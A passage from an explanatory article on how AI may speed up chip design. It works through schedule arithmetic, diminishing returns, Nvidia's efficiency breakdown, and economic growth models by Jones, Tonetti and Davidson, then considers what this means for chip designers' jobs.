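Real teams verify some parts of a chip while they design others, so adding up the steps gives only an approximation. But the prediction clearly requires AI to do most of the verification, the step where mistakes cost most. Krishna and colleagues expect teams to prepare tests of the whole design earlier, so that the agent can work toward them. People would then spend more time at the start deciding what a correct chip does.

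The prediction also stops at tape-out. Suppose that manufacturing, packaging and testing the first chips takes four months, and that AI doesn't shorten this.

| What the count includes | Shorter projects, in months | Longer projects, in months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | 18 → 3 | 36 → 6 | 6 |
| Design and one manufacturing run | 22 → 7 | 40 → 10 | 3.1 to 4 |
| Design and two runs, because the first chips have a fault | 26 → 11 | 44 → 14 | 2.4 to 3.1 |

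After such a cut, manufacturing would take up 40% to 57% of a project with one run, compared with 10% to 18% before. A fault that forces a second run would therefore take up a larger share of the schedule than it does now, which gives companies another reason to keep people checking the design.

Krishna and colleagues also expect a team that now works on one chip to explore many designs at once. The team can then choose the best of several finished designs before paying to manufacture one, although no single chip arrives sooner. The benefit depends on how well simulations predict which design will be best once manufactured.

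### How far small gains can go

Faster incremental work could still change chips a great deal if the gains kept compounding. An improvement of 5% a month gives

1.05^12 ≈ 1.80,

or about 80% a year, and it would make a design about 350 times better in ten years. No fixed design can keep this up, because the easiest improvements run out. ArchAgent, for example, gained 5.3% on Google's programs but only 0.9% on the programs that cache researchers had studied longest.

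Suppose instead that each month's gain is 10% smaller than the last, so the gains are 5%, 4.5%, 4.05% and so on. The design improves by 42% in the first year, but the total improvement never exceeds 64%.

People can then make further progress by finding a new method that leaves room for another round of refinement. If a new method arrives every five years and each one allows a further 64%, the long-run rate of improvement is

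1.64^(1/5) ≈ 1.10,

or about 10% a year. Now suppose AI completes each round of refinement in a day. Customers get the better design years earlier, but the long-run rate is still 10% a year because the next new method takes as long as before. AI would raise that rate only if it also brought new methods sooner, for instance by freeing engineers to look for them. This is a deliberately simple example, since new methods don't arrive on a schedule and some allow much more refinement than others.

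Benjamin Jones's model includes a similar effect. In the model, a technology at level Z grows at a rate proportional to Z^(φ − 1), and Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Suppose φ is −1 and automation suddenly makes research 25 times as fast. By the time the technology is five times better, growth has fallen by a factor of 5² = 25, back to its rate before automation. A sudden improvement in AI therefore tends to speed up progress more at first than in the long run.

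### Better designs or better factories?

The past record gives some indication of how much chip design can achieve without new manufacturing processes. Slides published by the National Academies show that the speed of a single Nvidia chip at running trained AI models rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years. They attribute this to five changes:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
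|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping some multiplications by zero (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 8% |

The factors multiply to 4,800, and their contributions add up to 100% on a logarithmic scale. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) has a similar breakdown for the first 1,000-fold gain, in which manufacturing contributed about 2.5-fold.

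On these figures, design contributed far more than new manufacturing processes. But the breakdown probably understates what the new processes contributed, because the circuits for the new instructions take up transistors, and newer processes fit more transistors on a chip. The comparison also counts a calculation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers, although the 4-bit calculation is much less precise.

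Most of the design gain came from changing how chips represent numbers and what a single instruction does, rather than from tuning existing layouts. According to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the new instructions made general-purpose graphics chips as efficient as specialised ones while keeping them programmable. In Henderson and Clark's terms, these changes look more like modular or architectural innovation than incremental improvement, though specialists could reasonably disagree. Shortening numbers also shows how a successful method runs out, since designers have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and can halve the length only twice more before reaching a single bit.

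This history suggests that AI could achieve a lot without a new transistor if it can find changes of this kind. Engineers can test many of them quickly by running an AI model with shorter numbers and measuring how much accuracy it loses. However, the history doesn't show that automated tuning could have produced a 5,000-fold gain.

### Weak links or an explosion?

Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks limit economy-wide growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, automation moves a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. A company switches when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain, but the benefit comes over the following decades as the machines improve.

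*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate falls to 57% if bottlenecks are stronger than the paper assumes. It also relies on ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks companies had automated each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

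Weak links limit what even perfect machines can do. In their model, making machines infinitely productive at a set of tasks that accounts for a share s of the economy raises output by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which corresponds to θ = −2.3 in Benjamin Jones's model. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If machines did all the tasks that people could do remotely on a computer, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. The formula holds the work on other tasks fixed, so it leaves out any gain from moving people and money to them.

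Jones and Tonetti simulate how growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues its historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines at every task improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In slides for a May 2026 talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones puts growth in the fast scenario at 13% a year by 2040. Infinite income is impossible, so in practice growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

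*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how fields of research help one another. For example, better chips help software research, and better software helps chip research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of these feedback loops is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, growth becomes explosive in less than six years when AI fully automates software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

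Whether progress levels off or accelerates depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to better chips and software that add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would total about 20%. If each gain were instead 10% larger than the one before, progress would keep accelerating for as long as that continued.

The two papers conflict less than their results suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, while Jones and Tonetti find that a permanent set of human tasks does prevent it. In Benjamin Jones's formula, with θ = −1 and unlimited machines, halving the share of tasks that people do makes research four times as fast:

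| Share of tasks that people still do | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 400 |

If the share of tasks that people still do halves every year, research speeds up fourfold every year. If automation stops at the incremental tasks, and these are 80% of the total, the speed-up stays at 25-fold. The main disagreement is over how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and neither model derives that rate from the nature of the tasks.

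### AI that improves its own chips

Chip design is part of such a loop, because AI runs on chips it now helps design. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its TPUs, and OpenAI says its models helped with the Jalapeño chip. Igor Markov told Tom's Hardware that AI accelerators are especially well suited to this optimisation because their structure is very regular and nobody has studied them systematically.

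The chip-design loop is slower than one that involves only software. A 24-month design followed by a four-month manufacturing run takes 28 months. If AI cut the design time to four months, a round would take eight, so a company could complete three rounds in the time that one takes now. Before the next round could benefit fully, the company would also have to make the chips in large numbers, install them and train new models on them. A better program can go into use the day it is finished, which may be why Davidson and colleagues' simulation puts nearly all of the automation in software.

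Each round also has to bring a worthwhile gain. Shorter rounds don't help much if AI makes the new chip only 1% faster by tuning a design that was already good. They help more if AI can find changes as productive as the shorter number formats, or if factories also adopt new processes faster. In the breakdown of Nvidia's gains, better manufacturing accounted for a threefold gain over 12 years, or just under 10% a year.

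### What happens to chip designers?

The current evidence on designers' jobs comes mostly from a few industry experts. Tom's Hardware says that chip design is not among the occupations AI threatens to eliminate, and Markov sees teams producing more without getting smaller. The magazine also reports that companies want engineers who are fluent with AI coding assistants, a skill they were not looking for six months earlier. These are only impressions, and companies could hire fewer designers without describing it as a cut.

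Benjamin Jones's model helps explain why automation might not shrink a team. Suppose people do all the tasks until machines take over 80% of them, with θ = −1 and the same total budget. If machines are only as cost-effective as people, people's share of the budget falls from 100% to 20%. If machines are ten times as cost-effective, people's share is 44%, and at 100 times it is 71%. As the automated tasks get cheaper, the team can spend more on the remaining ones. But the model assumes that people are equally good at every task, so it can't show whether the new work goes to the same engineers whose old work was automated.

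Cheaper design may also lead to more designs. Tom's Hardware cites Jevons' paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can increase its use so much that total consumption rises. Borivoje Nikolić told the magazine that he expects engineers to use the time they save on designs they would not have dared to attempt before. Krishna and colleagues likewise expect companies to make chips for uses where too few would sell to justify the cost today.

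If each design needs a sixth of the labour, the amount of work for designers depends on how many more designs companies start:

| Increase in the number of designs | Total design work compared with before |
|---|---|
| 3 times as many | Half |
| 6 times as many | The same |
| 12 times as many | Twice as much |

Manufacturing costs make a sixfold increase harder to achieve. Suppose a chip costs $90 million to design and $30 million to manufacture for the first time. Cutting the design cost to a sixth lowers the total by a factor of only 2.7, from $120 million to $45 million. Chips made with older, less expensive processes would benefit more.

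AI's effect on pay depends on whether it takes over all of a job or only part. In the talk slides, Charles Jones suggests that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise wages if the worker is still needed for the rest, as with radiologists. Wages fall if AI does the whole job, as he expects for Uber drivers. An engineer who only tunes tool settings is more like the driver, while one who also decides what the chip should do still has work that current agents leave to people.
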